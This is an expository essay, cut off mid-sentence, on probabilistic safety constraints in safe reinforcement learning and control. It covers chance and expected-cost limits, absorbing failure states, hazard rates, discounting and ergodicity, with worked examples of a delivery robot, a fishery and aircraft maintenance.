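# Probabilistic safety limits when a single failure is irreversible

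## Safety limits stated as probabilities, and failures that end everything

A probabilistic safety limit bounds how often a system whose behaviour is partly random may fail, or how much harm it may do on average. Within that bound, the designer is free to pursue other goals, such as speed or low fuel use. Control engineers write such limits for aircraft, cars and medical devices. Researchers also use them in safe reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward under safety requirements, and lately in fine-tuning language models. The limits are probabilistic because, as Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) explain in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, a system whose motion involves chance can be guaranteed safe only up to some probability.

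Some failures can be reversed, but others are permanent. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares two failures. In the first, a building's cooling system lets the rooms reach 26 °C on a summer day when the target was 23 °C. The occupants complain, and the temperature comes down again. In the second, an airline plans its routes to save fuel, and an aircraft crashes. An engineer can write the same formula for both cases, with the same symbol for the permitted probability of failure.

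### States, actions and episodes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, for instance a robot's position and battery charge, and takes an action. Chance then settles the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. These are the transition probabilities. Each step also yields a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing its job. The rule by which the system chooses its actions is its policy, and one bounded run from a starting state to an end is an episode: a trip, a task, a conversation or a training rollout. In one line,

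$$s_0\sim\rho,\qquad a_h\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_h),\qquad s_{h+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h),\qquad h=0,1,\dots,H.$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, $\pi$ is the policy, $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $H$ is the last step of the episode. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from".

A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety limit. The designer looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those that meet the limit. Below, $\mathbb{P}_\pi$ is the probability of an event, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ the average of a quantity, over all the runs that policy $\pi$ could produce. These runs share a policy and a world and differ only by chance, and most of them never take place.

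### Four ways to write the limit

Let $c(s,a)$ be a safety cost between 0 and 1 for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. Let $d$ be a permitted cost and $\delta$ a permitted probability.

| Limit | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost constraint | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\right]\le d$ | Averaged over all possible runs, the summed cost is at most $d$. |
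| Per-step chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_h\in U\right]\le\delta$ for every $h$ | At any one step, at most a share $\delta$ of possible runs is in an unsafe state. |
| Joint chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_h\in U\text{ for some }h\right]\le\delta$ | At most a share $\delta$ of possible runs is ever unsafe. |
| Sample-path constraint | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\le d\right]=1$ | With probability one, a run's own summed cost is at most $d$. |

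*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulations, most of them closely related to these. The expected-cost constraint is one of the most popular because it gives safety cost the same mathematical form as reward, so an algorithm can trade one against the other at a chosen rate and optimise the result with familiar tools. But an average doesn't show how the cost is distributed across runs. A policy with an expected cost of 1 may incur a cost of 1 on every run, or a cost of 100 on one run in a hundred and nothing on the rest.

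Many versions also discount the cost at step $h$ by multiplying it by $\gamma^h$, where $\gamma$ is a little below one. With $\gamma=0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as the same crash at the start, which is an odd way to weight a crash.

A per-step chance constraint can allow a much higher probability of failure over a whole episode than a joint constraint with the same limit. In an episode of 100 steps, each with a 1% probability of being unsafe, the probability that at least one step is unsafe depends on how the steps are related. It is 1% if the same runs are unsafe at every step, 63.4% if the steps are independent, and 100% if a different 1% of runs is unsafe at each step. All three systems meet a per-step limit of 1%, but only the first meets a joint limit of 1%. Schmid and colleagues (2023) argue that, for tasks with a definite end, a guarantee on the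 whole trajectory is generally more meaningful than a guarantee on each step.

A joint limit is harder to compute with, because whether a run has been safe depends on its entire history. Designers often replace it with a sum. Boole's inequality, the rule that the probability of "A or B" is at most the probability of A plus the probability of B, gives

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_h\in U\text{ for some }h\right]\;\le\;\sum_{h=0}^{H}\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_h\in U\right]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\text{number of unsafe steps}\right].$$

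A designer who keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$ therefore also meets the joint limit. But a policy can meet the joint limit even if its expected number of unsafe steps is above $\delta$, so over long runs this stricter substitute can rule out acceptable policies. In the example above, the sum is 1 in all three cases, so the inequality shows only that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most 100%.

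A sample-path constraint applies to individual runs rather than to the average across runs. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, a paper from operations research, states it for systems that run forever as a requirement that the time-average cost of a run lie below a given value with probability one. For some classes of process this is equivalent to a limit on the expected average cost, but for many it is not. Suppose a coin toss at the start commits a machine to a cost of either 0 or 1 per step forever. Its expected average cost is one half, which meets a limit of one half on that average, even though half of the possible runs exceed the limit at every step.

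Even this strict form can miss a failure that happens only once. One unit of cost averaged over an endless run is zero, so a crash would not count against the limit unless the modeller keeps assigning cost after it. The finite sum in the table avoids this problem. If a crash costs 1 and $d$ is less than 1, the limit rules out every policy with a nonzero probability of a crash.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses an intermediate form, which limits the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget $d$, so that $\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{total cost}\le d]\ge 1-\delta$. This is a sample-path constraint when $\delta=0$, but when $\delta>0$, up to a fraction $\delta$ of runs may exceed the budget by any amount.

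None of the four formulas specifies when the limit begins to apply. Wachi and colleagues divide the algorithms in their survey into those that aim to reach the required level of safety only once learning has converged and those that also aim for safety during training. The first group usually limits summed cost and only encourages safety before convergence. The second usually uses limits that hold at every step with probability one. Failures during training only add expense for a robot that learns by breaking cheap parts, but if a system can fail only once, training episodes are as dangerous as any others unless they take place in a simulator.

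### Absorbing states

An absorbing state is one that a system never leaves, whatever action is taken. To make the joint chance constraint tractable, Schmid and colleagues (2026) merge all unsafe states into a single absorbing state, written $x^\dagger$. The final state then shows whether a run was ever unsafe. If the real system can return from danger, they add a marker to the state that switches from 1 to 0 at the first violation and never switches back. For example, if a room overheats and then cools, the marker stays at 0.

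An absorbing state in a mathematical model does not necessarily represent a disaster. *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the subject, treats every ordinary episode as ending in an absorbing state that yields zero reward forever after. A finished game of chess ends in such a state, but the players can start another game. A failure is a catastrophe, in the sense used here, when the system enters an absorbing state that prevents any further episodes of value.

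A controller that treats the two kinds of failure alike can choose an action that is certain to fail because doing so lowers its expected cost. Schmid and colleagues show this with a one-step example. One action has zero cost and always ends in an unsafe state. The other has a cost of 1 and ends safely half the time. The safety limit requires at least 25% of runs to end safely. The policy that meets this limit at the lowest expected cost chooses each action with probability one half, which gives safety in exactly 25% of runs at an expected cost of one half. Always taking the second action would double the safety to 50%. A safe run has a cost of 1 under either policy, so the mixed policy has a lower expected cost only because half of its runs take the action that always fails.

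Counting the savings from failed runs may be sensible for the building, since a warm afternoon does save electricity. It is absurd for the airline, because nobody benefits from the fuel a crashed aircraft did not burn. The remedy in the 2026 paper is to minimise the cost of safe runs only, which removes the reward for failing but does not change the permitted probability of failure.

### Hazard and survival

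The hazard is the probability of catastrophe in the next step or episode, given survival so far. The idea came from the study of human mortality, and reliability engineers adopted it in the mid-twentieth century. IEEE's *Hazard Function* lists "failure rate" as another name for it. A hazard is an ordinary probability when time is divided into episodes, but a rate, such as failures per hour, when time is continuous. *Surviving Lawlessness, Pt. 2* (2024), an introductory piece on survival statistics, gives the example of students, for whom the hazard of graduating in year four is the probability that someone who has not yet graduated will do so that year.

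Let $T$ be the number of the episode in which catastrophe strikes, and let $p_n=\mathbb{P}(T=n\mid T\ge n)$ be the hazard in episode $n$. To survive $n$ episodes, a system must survive the first $n-1$ and then the $n$th:

$$\mathbb{P}(T>n)=\mathbb{P}(T>n-1)\,(1-p_n).$$

Applying the same step to $n-1$, then to $n-2$, and so on down to the first episode gives a product over all the episodes, the form in which Rodríguez also writes survival in discrete time:

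$$\mathbb{P}(T>n)=(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

If the hazard has the same value $p$ in every episode, this becomes

$$\mathbb{P}(T>n)=(1-p)^n.$$

The derivation does not assume that the episodes are independent, because hazard is defined as conditional on survival so far, which accounts for any dependence between them.

With $p=1\%$, the probability of survival is 90.4% after 10 episodes, about 50% after 69, and 0.7% after 500. For any constant hazard above zero, it tends to zero. Schmid and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe at every step of an endless run is zero, and that engineers of such systems therefore favour per-step limits. This works only if the system can recover from an unsafe state. If the unsafe state is absorbing, the probability of being in it at step $h$ equals the probability of having entered it by step $h$,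 which can only grow. A limit on the hazard can still stay fixed indefinitely, such as "at most 1% per episode" applied to each episode that the system survives to begin.

### The delivery robot

Recent work on ergodicity in reinforcement learning gives the example of a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step on the road. The direct route takes 10 steps and has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and has no such risk. The direct route averages about $0.99\times100-10=89$ points per trip, and the safe route averages $100-20=80$. An operator who maximises the average for a single trip therefore chooses the direct route.

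The operator can do so under a safety limit that sounds strict. If an episode is one trip, the direct route exactly meets a joint chance constraint of 1%, and it also meets an expected-cost constraint of 0.01 when destruction has a cost of 1. Only a sample-path constraint with a budget below 1 forces the robot onto the safe route.

By the survival formula, a robot has a probability of $0.99^{100}=0.366$ of surviving 100 direct trips, and so a 63.4% probability of being destroyed. If the operator had defined the whole series as one episode, a joint limit of 1% would have ruled out the direct route. A hazard of 1% per trip, spread evenly over 10 steps, is only about 0.1% per step. The danger is the same whether it is stated per step, per trip or per series, so a limit means little without a stated unit of exposure. An operator who cares about the whole series has to set a total limit for it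 and divide that total among the trips. The ergodicity argument centres on a separate question, which is how the direct route affects the points that one robot collects over its lifetime.

Now suppose that the 1% were the chance of a late delivery. The chance of at least one failure in 100 trips would still be 63.4%, but hardly anyone would mind, because the operator could refund the customer and send the robot out again. The operator can expect one late delivery in 100 trips and about ten in 1,000. If forty of the 1,000 are late, the operator can see from that one robot's record that the limit does not hold, and can change the route. Income from the punctual deliveries also helps cover the refunds.

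A robot can be destroyed only once, so its record contains either no such failure or one, as the last entry. A destroyed robot can't go on to make the 99 successful trips that would bring its failure rate down to 1%, and no later trip can make up for the loss. This makes it unclear what a limit of "at most 1% per episode" promises.

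## Expected cost and probability of failure when failure can happen only once

For a failure that can happen only once, an expected-cost constraint and a joint chance constraint can be the same limit. Suppose that a run incurs a cost of 1 at the step on which it enters the absorbing state $x^\dagger$, and no cost at any other step. Let $Z_h$ equal 1 if the run enters $x^\dagger$ at step $h$, and 0 otherwise. A run that never leaves $x^\dagger$ cannot enter it twice, so its total cost is either 0 or 1, and the average of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1:

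$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} Z_h\right]=0\cdot\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{no failure}]+1\cdot\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{P}_\pi\left[s_h=x^\dagger\text{ for some }h\right].$$

Boole's inequality becomes an equality here, because a system that fails at step 3 cannot fail again at step 7. For example, the delivery robot must survive $n-1$ trips on the direct route before it can be destroyed on trip $n$, so the probability of destruction on that trip is $0.99^{n-1}\times0.01$. Over 100 trips these probabilities add up to 63.4%, which matches the survival formula. Adding the 1% hazard of each trip would give 100%, because that sum includes trips that a destroyed robot never makes.

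A designer can therefore pass a limit on the probability of catastrophe to any algorithm that handles expected costs. If destruction costs $K$ and the limit on expected cost is $d$, the permitted probability is $d/K$, so only the ratio matters. But the equivalence holds only if destruction is the only cost in the sum. Suppose that a dent costs 0.01, destruction costs 1 and the limit is 0.05. The limit is then met both by a policy that averages five dents per run and never destroys the robot, and by one that causes no dents but destroys the robot in one run out of twenty.

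### Counting every unsafe step

Many formulations assign a cost to each step in an unsafe state. When that state is absorbing, a run that enters it accumulates cost until the episode ends, so the total measures time spent in failure. With a hazard of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the probability of ever failing is 9.5%. The expected number of unsafe steps is about 4.9, because a run that fails spends 51 steps in the failed state on average. A designer who limits that number to 0.1 would reject this policy, although it meets a joint limit of 10% on the probability of ever failing.

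The sum can also rank policies in the wrong order. Schmid and colleagues (2023) compare two policies over three steps. One has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying unsafe, so its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.3. The other has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last step, which gives 0.2. An algorithm that penalises the sum selects the second policy, even though it is twice as likely to fail. A larger penalty doesn't help because it multiplies both numbers.

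Their model of a fishery shows the same effect in a system that hardly ever recovers. Once the stock falls below 13 units of biomass, it has almost no chance of growing back, even if fishing stops. The task is to catch as much as possible in 100 steps, with at least a 75% probability that the stock never falls below that level. A policy penalised for every step below the level fishes cautiously until few steps remain, then fishes the stock to collapse. A policy penalised only once fishes harder from the start, and takes whatever is left when the risk of collapse is high. It catches 130.13 units on average, against 121.69 for the other policy, at the same 75% safety. Neither policy accounts for the value of fishing after the 100 steps.

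### Discounting

Discounting can hide a late failure almost completely. Take an endless run with a constant hazard $p=0.001$ per step, a cost of 1 on entering $x^\dagger$ and a discount factor $\gamma=0.99$. The run fails at step $h$ if it survives the $h$ steps before it and then fails, so the expected discounted cost is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h(1-p)^h\,p=\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)}=\frac{0.001}{1-0.99\times0.999}\approx0.091.$$

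This policy meets a limit of 0.1, although it is certain to fail eventually and half of its runs fail within 693 steps.

The discounted cost of 0.091 is also a probability, but of a different event. Suppose that after each step the run continues with probability 0.99 and otherwise stops harmlessly, so that it lasts 100 steps on average. The discounted cost is the probability that the run fails before it stops harmlessly. A limit on discounted cost is therefore a joint limit for a run of random length. If the real system operates for 10,000 steps, the limit mostly concerns the first few hundred.

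A policy that is certain to crash at step 500 still meets a limit of 0.01 on discounted cost. The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes a constraint on the discounted number of steps in unsafe states, but counting every unsafe step does not guarantee that the probability of failure stays within the limit either. For the same crash in an endless run, the discounted number is about 0.66, although the probability of failure is 1.

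Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting can weaken such a limit in an episode of fixed length. Their starting point is a cost limit that, without discounting, keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$ and therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most $\delta$. If the designer discounts both sides of that limit, the guarantee becomes

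$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[\text{failure}]\le\kappa\,\delta,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{H+1}\sum_{k=0}^{H}\gamma^{-k}.$$

For an episode of 500 steps and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\kappa$ is about 30, so a nominal limit of 1% guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 30%. A policy whose failures all come at the last step can reach that figure. Dividing the permitted cost by $\kappa$, as the paper proposes, restores the guarantee but makes the constraint stricter for policies that fail early.

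### Long-run averages and the failure rate among survivors

For systems with no planned end, engineers often limit the average cost per step over an endless run. A single cost incurred on entering $x^\dagger$ averages out to zero over such a run, whether the hazard is one in ten or one in a billion. If every step after failure instead has a cost of 1, the average tends to 1 on each run that ever fails, so its expected value is the probability of ever failing. That probability is 1 under any constant hazard above zero, so the expected average cost is again the same for the careful policy and the reckless one.

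An alternative is to limit the failure rate among the systems that are still working. Constrained models of aircraft maintenance do this by limiting the asymptotic failure rate, which is the hazard that remains after long operation. They are used to look for a cheap maintenance policy within that limit.

A small invented example shows how the rate depends on maintenance. An aircraft part is either sound or worn. A sound part never causes a crash, but it wears out on one flight in ten. A worn part causes a crash on 1% of flights. If the aircraft survives such a flight, mechanics replace the part with probability $m$. The transitions among surviving aircraft are

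$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.99\,m&0.99\,(1-m)\end{pmatrix},$$

where the first row starts from a sound part and the second from a worn one. The second row adds up to 0.99, and the missing 0.01 is the probability of a crash. After many flights, the survivors settle into a stable mixture of sound and worn parts, and each further flight multiplies the probability of survival by the same factor $\mu$. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of $Q$, and the asymptotic failure rate is $1-\mu$.

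If the mechanics never replace a worn part, every surviving aircraft eventually flies with one, and the crash rate is 1% per flight. If they replace it half the time, about one in six surviving aircraft has a worn part, and the rate falls to 0.17%. If they always replace it, the rate is 0.09%. A limit of 0.2% therefore rules out only the first policy, although a crash is eventually certain under all three.

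This limit is weak because systems drop out of the calculation once they fail. A policy that destroyed half of all aircraft on their first flight and none afterwards would have an asymptotic failure rate of zero. A limit on the hazard at every flight, including the first, would exclude that policy. Neither limit bounds the total probability of catastrophe over an unlimited number of flights.

### The failure flag

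A joint chance constraint bounds that total for a run of fixed length, but it depends on the run's history, which makes dynamic programming difficult. Dynamic programming, the standard method for Markov decision processes, works backwards from the last step. For each state, it finds the action that minimizes the immediate cost plus the expected later cost, using the values already found for the next step. This works only if the present state contains everything relevant to the future. A robot's position alone is not enough, because two runs can reach the same position with different safety records.

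Schmid and colleagues solve this by adding one binary number to the state, the marker described earlier. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the flag follows the rule

$$b_0=\mathbf{1}[s_0\notin U],\qquad b_{h+1}=b_h\cdot\mathbf{1}[s_{h+1}\notin U].$$

The final flag $b_H$ is 1 if the run was never unsafe, so its average is the probability of staying safe. The designer then pays a reward $\lambda$ for finishing with the flag at 1. If $\ell_h$ is the operating cost at step $h$, such as fuel, the backward calculation is

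$$J_H(s,b)=\ell_H(s)-\lambda b,$$

$$J_h(s,b)=\min_a\left\{\ell_h(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[J_{h+1}(s_{h+1},b_{h+1})\mid s_h=s,\,b_h=b,\,a_h=a\right]\right\}.$$

If the reward is too low, the policy fails too often, but raising it increases the policy's cost. The algorithm searches for the smallest reward that meets the safety requirement by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In one simulated steering task with a required safety of 60%, this method found a policy with a cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for an older method based on Boole's inequality.

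The best policy may be a random choice between two others. Suppose the requirement is 90% safety and the search narrows to two policies, one with 85% safety and the other with 95% safety but a higher expected cost. The operator tosses a fair coin before the run and follows the chosen policy to the end. Over many runs, the overall safety is 90%. An operator who makes only one run has a 50% chance of using the policy with a 15% probability of failure.

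*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) extends the flag to tasks where the system must reach a target and avoid danger on the way. The flag is then 0 if the run has failed, 1 if it is still safely under way and 2 if it has reached the target. The paper also replaces the search over rewards with two linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem, which give an exact answer when there are finitely many states and actions.

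In Schmid and colleagues' simulation of a vehicle that has to stay inside a safe area, raising the probability of staying safe from exactly 90% to 94.7%, the highest achievable, increased the cost from 3.63 to 11.87. Those figures come from a model that divides the area into a coarse grid. When they ran the 90% policy 10,000 times on the original continuous model, it stayed safe in only 86.35% of runs. The flag makes the constraint solvable for the model, but the guarantee is only as accurate as the model's transition probabilities.

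### Policies that fail on purpose

Once the flag has switched to 0, a run can lose no more safety reward, so the optimal policy only minimises operating cost. The policy can also steer a run towards failure to save that cost. In the one-step example from the 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues, the standard method chose a policy with a 25% probability of staying safe when 50% was available, because the action that always failed had no operating cost.

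The same paper tests this behaviour on a simulated wheeled robot. Schmid and colleagues also call it a delivery robot, but it is different from the one in the running example, for which destruction forfeits 100 points and is never a saving. Their robot must have a probability of at least 0.6 of reaching a target within 15 steps without entering forbidden areas, while using as little propulsion as possible. The standard policy sometimes kept the robot near the starting point instead of heading for the target, using almost no propulsion, and otherwise took a long, cautious route. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the average cost of its successful runs was 21.8. A policy that minimised the cost of only the safe runs reduced this average to 19.7.

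The paper also compares the two methods in four arrangements of obstacles, again with a required safety of 0.6 and 1,000 runs for each policy:

| Obstacles | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
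| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

The failed runs under the standard policy cost less than 1 because the robot barely moved. Under the new policy, failures happened during risky manoeuvres close to obstacles, and successful runs cost about 1% to 24% less than under the standard policy. Schmid and colleagues also varied the required safety in the slit arrangement. Under the standard method, this changed only the share of runs that remained at the start. The cost of successful runs stayed the same, so an operator would gain nothing on those runs by accepting more risk.

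In these simulations, failure includes arriving late or not at all, so a robot that stays at the start fails without being damaged. The results show that a policy can exploit failures that carry a low penalty, but they do not include a robot that wrecks itself to save energy. The fishery example is closer to that case because the policy destroys a stock that will not recover.

The new method gives each complete run a weight between 0 and 1. The policy minimises the weighted cost, and the weighted probability of a safe run must reach the required level. An unsafe run gets weight zero, so its low cost no longer brings down the average. Excluding only unsafe runs would create another perverse incentive, because the policy could remove a high-cost run from the calculation by crashing it. The method therefore also gives weight zero to safe runs above a certain cost, so that crashing them does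 not reduce the weighted cost. To compute the weights, the algorithm includes the cost so far in the state and decides after the last step whether the run counts.

The weights leave some policies tied. In the one-step example, always taking the safer action gives a weighted cost of 0.25 when its safe runs have half weight. So does the policy with only 25% safety when its safe runs have full weight. Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies. As they write it, however, that step also uses weighted safety, and both policies in this example again score 0.25. They found no measurable ambiguity of this kind in the larger simulations.

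Under the new method, a required safety of 0.6 still allows four runs in ten to fail, even if each manoeuvre is sensible. Computation is also an obstacle, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reinforcement learning can avoid the grid, but in these tests it took 91 to 132 minutes and found worse policies in three of the four arrangements. Schmid and colleagues leave tests on physical systems to future work.

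### Training resets after a failure

Two safe-learning papers from 2026 still rely on expected cost in practice. The theory of Mestres and colleagues covers a direct limit on the probability of a collision or other violation during an episode, but using this limit tended to stall learning when they trained a humanoid robot and a small drone. They suggest that the signal may be too sparse, because each episode yields a single yes or no, which gives the algorithm little information about which action to change. They used a discounted sum of safety costs instead. The trained policies violated the safety conditions much less often than policies from a standard unconstrained algorithm, but Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some assumptions of their theory.

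In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm meant to keep every training episode safe, as well as the final policy. It simulates each candidate policy in many plausible models of the world and accepts the policy only if its expected cost stays below a limit in all of them. Under their assumptions, which include at least one policy already known to be safe, the true expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. They also ran a version of the algorithm on a remote-controlled car that had to drive around a stack of tyres, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost. Adding up the costs of these collisions makes sense because the car can hit the tyres and drive again. If destruction of the car were included in the same sum as a cost of $K$, a limit of $d$ would permit a probability of destruction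 of up to $d/K$ in one episode and up to $d/K$ again in the next.

Both methods learn from repeated episodes, so something has to return the system to a starting state after each one. A simulator does this automatically when a simulated robot falls. To estimate the probability of violation to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the formula of Mestres and colleagues requires at least 87,000 simulated episodes for each policy update. At a failure rate of 1%, that means about 870 failures per update, and training continues after every one. On hardware, a person has to reset the system, which Vignola and colleagues name as a limitation of their method.

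Schmid and colleagues (2023) describe the standard joint-constrained problem as suited to systems that return to their initial state after each run and repeat the task infinitely often. That is true of a simulator, but not of a deployed system that can be destroyed. Suppose the delivery robot has a 1% chance of being lost on each direct trip. In a simulator that replaces it after each loss, it completes an average of 99 deliveries in 100 trips. A single real robot with the same policy and no replacement completes an average of about 63.

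## What ergodicity means and what the ergodicity argument proves

The difference between 99 deliveries and 63 comes from two ways of averaging. An ensemble average covers many parallel runs at one moment, and a time average covers one run over a long time. A process is ergodic if the two are equal. The concept comes from nineteenth-century physics, where it was used to describe a gas by averaging over its possible states instead of following it through time. Since about 2011, the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators have argued that economists rely on ensemble averages where time averages matter. Researchers in reinforcement learning have taken up the argument, and some writers on catastrophic risk cite it as a reason to distrust expected value when a failure is irreversible.

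### Ergodic chains, decision processes and rewards

The delivery robot comes from *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), which applies the word "ergodic" to three different things. The first two concern movement between states. Fixing the policy of a Markov decision process leaves a Markov chain, which is ergodic if the system can get from any state to any other and does not become trapped in a fixed cycle. The decision process as a whole is ergodic if, under every deterministic policy, all its states form a single class that the system keeps revisiting.

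The definition of an ergodic reward process is about averages. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$. The process is strongly ergodic if, with probability one,

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}r_k\qquad\text{for every step }t.$$

It is asymptotically ergodic if the ensemble average only approaches the time average eventually:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}r_k.$$

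To see the difference, suppose that the crowd on the direct route breaks the robot on 1% of trips, but the robot can be repaired and has a 50% chance of returning to work after each trip it misses. A completed trip is worth 90 points and any other trip is worth nothing. In the long run, the robot is in working order for 98% of trips and averages about 87.4 points per trip. Every such robot has the same long-run average, and the chain is ergodic. But if a whole fleet starts in working order, it averages $0.99\times90=89.1$ points on the first trip, which is above the long-run average, so the rewards are only asymptotically ergodic. They would be strongly ergodic if about 2% of the fleet were already in repair on the first trip. Baumann and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that an ergodic chain has strongly ergodic rewards if it starts in its long-run mixture of states.

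Now suppose the damage is permanent. A destroyed robot can't return to work, so neither the chain nor the decision process is ergodic. The fleet's average on trip $n$ is $89.1\times0.99^{n-1}$, which tends to zero. Each robot's time average also tends to zero, because the robot collects a finite number of points before its destruction and none afterwards. The rewards are not strongly ergodic, since the fleet's average on the first trip is 89.1 and the long-run time average is 0, but they are asymptotically ergodic.

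This follows from another theorem in the same paper. A closed class is a set of states that the system cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. If a finite chain has only one closed class and does not cycle, its rewards are asymptotically ergodic, because the system ends up in that class wherever it starts. On the direct route, the only closed class is destruction, so the robot's rewards are asymptotically ergodic even though it is certain to be destroyed eventually. Baumann and colleagues nevertheless give the robot as an example of non-ergodic rewards, which is correct only in the strong sense.

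Runs of a finite chain can have different long-run averages only if the chain has at least two closed classes. Suppose the robot has to pass through the crowd once, with a 1% risk, to reach a district where every route is safe. Then 99% of such robots average 80 points per trip in the long run, and 1% average zero. The ensemble average settles at 79.2, but no individual robot has that long-run average. Baumann and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the robot may be sent to a small town or a big city. A policy chosen for the average of the two may be suboptimal in both.

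### A coin game with a rising mean and falling fortunes

The best-known example in this literature has no absorbing state. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann describe a player who starts with one dollar and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads increases the player's current wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

Mean wealth grows by 5% per toss, because $\tfrac12\times1.5+\tfrac12\times0.6=1.05$. But a long run contains about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$. That is a factor of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$ per toss, so a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% with each toss.

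| Tosses | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | \$1.10 | \$0.90 | 25% |
| 100 | \$131.50 | \$0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about \$$1.5\times10^{21}$ | about \$$10^{-23}$ | about 0.01% |

A shrinking group of extremely rich players accounts for the rising mean. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) attributes this kind of discrepancy to the order in which two limits are taken. Average wealth grows by 5% per toss if the number of players goes to infinity first, but it shrinks by about 5% per toss if the number of tosses goes to infinity first, however many players there were at the start.

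Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each toss adds either 0.405 or −0.511 to the logarithm of wealth, with an expected value of −0.053. This expected value is the same on every toss, and the average over one long run converges to it with probability one. Peters and Gell-Mann call a quantity with both properties an ergodic observable, and they propose judging a gamble by the expected value of such a quantity. The quantity is the logarithmic growth rate when gains multiply and the change in dollars when they add. If every toss paid 50 cents or cost 40 cents regardless of wealth, the average gain of 5 cents would be a good guide to a long run.

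### The argument against expected value

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A deployed system or a single person lives through one run.
2. An expected value is an average over parallel runs.
3. In a non-ergodic process, that average can differ from what happens in one long run.
4. Expected value is therefore the wrong guide for a system that has only one run.

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) objects that he does not live "spread out across a multiverse" and can't collect the winnings of his copies in parallel worlds. Peters and Gell-Mann allow that a large group can do something similar if it shares its resources.

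If two players in the coin game pool their wealth and split it equally after every toss, their typical loss falls to about 0.2% per toss. Three players who do the same typically gain about 1.6% per toss. An operator with many robots can likewise use the income from the survivors to replace those it loses. The argument therefore applies to a single irreplaceable system, or to a whole fleet that can fail at once.

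The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb applies the argument to ruin. He argues that the order of events matters because nothing comes after ruin, and that problems involving ruin do not allow for cost-benefit analysis. Taken literally, the second claim is too strong. A real robot has some chance of destruction on every route, including the one labelled safe, so an operator still has to compare a smaller chance of ruin with a larger one. The claim also depends on what counts as ruin. A gambler who loses the evening's cash has to stop playing that night, but can still weigh the costs and benefits of the evening.

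### The robot's lifetime in ordinary expected value

The direct route looks better than the safe route when the operator compares single trips. Over a lifetime, the comparison changes even if the operator does nothing more than maximise expected points. To earn anything on trip $k$, a robot on the direct route must survive all $k$ trips. Its expected total over $n$ trips is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}0.99^k\times90=8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n),$$

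while a robot on the safe route collects $80n$.

| Trips | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 |

For 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total. This calculation is an ensemble average and does not assume ergodicity. Judging each trip separately misled the operator because it put no value on the deliveries that a destroyed robot would never make.

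The operator can also include that value when judging a single trip. Let $V$ be the points that the robot can expect after this trip if it survives. The direct route is worth $0.99\,(90+V)$ and the safe route $80+V$, so the direct route is better only if

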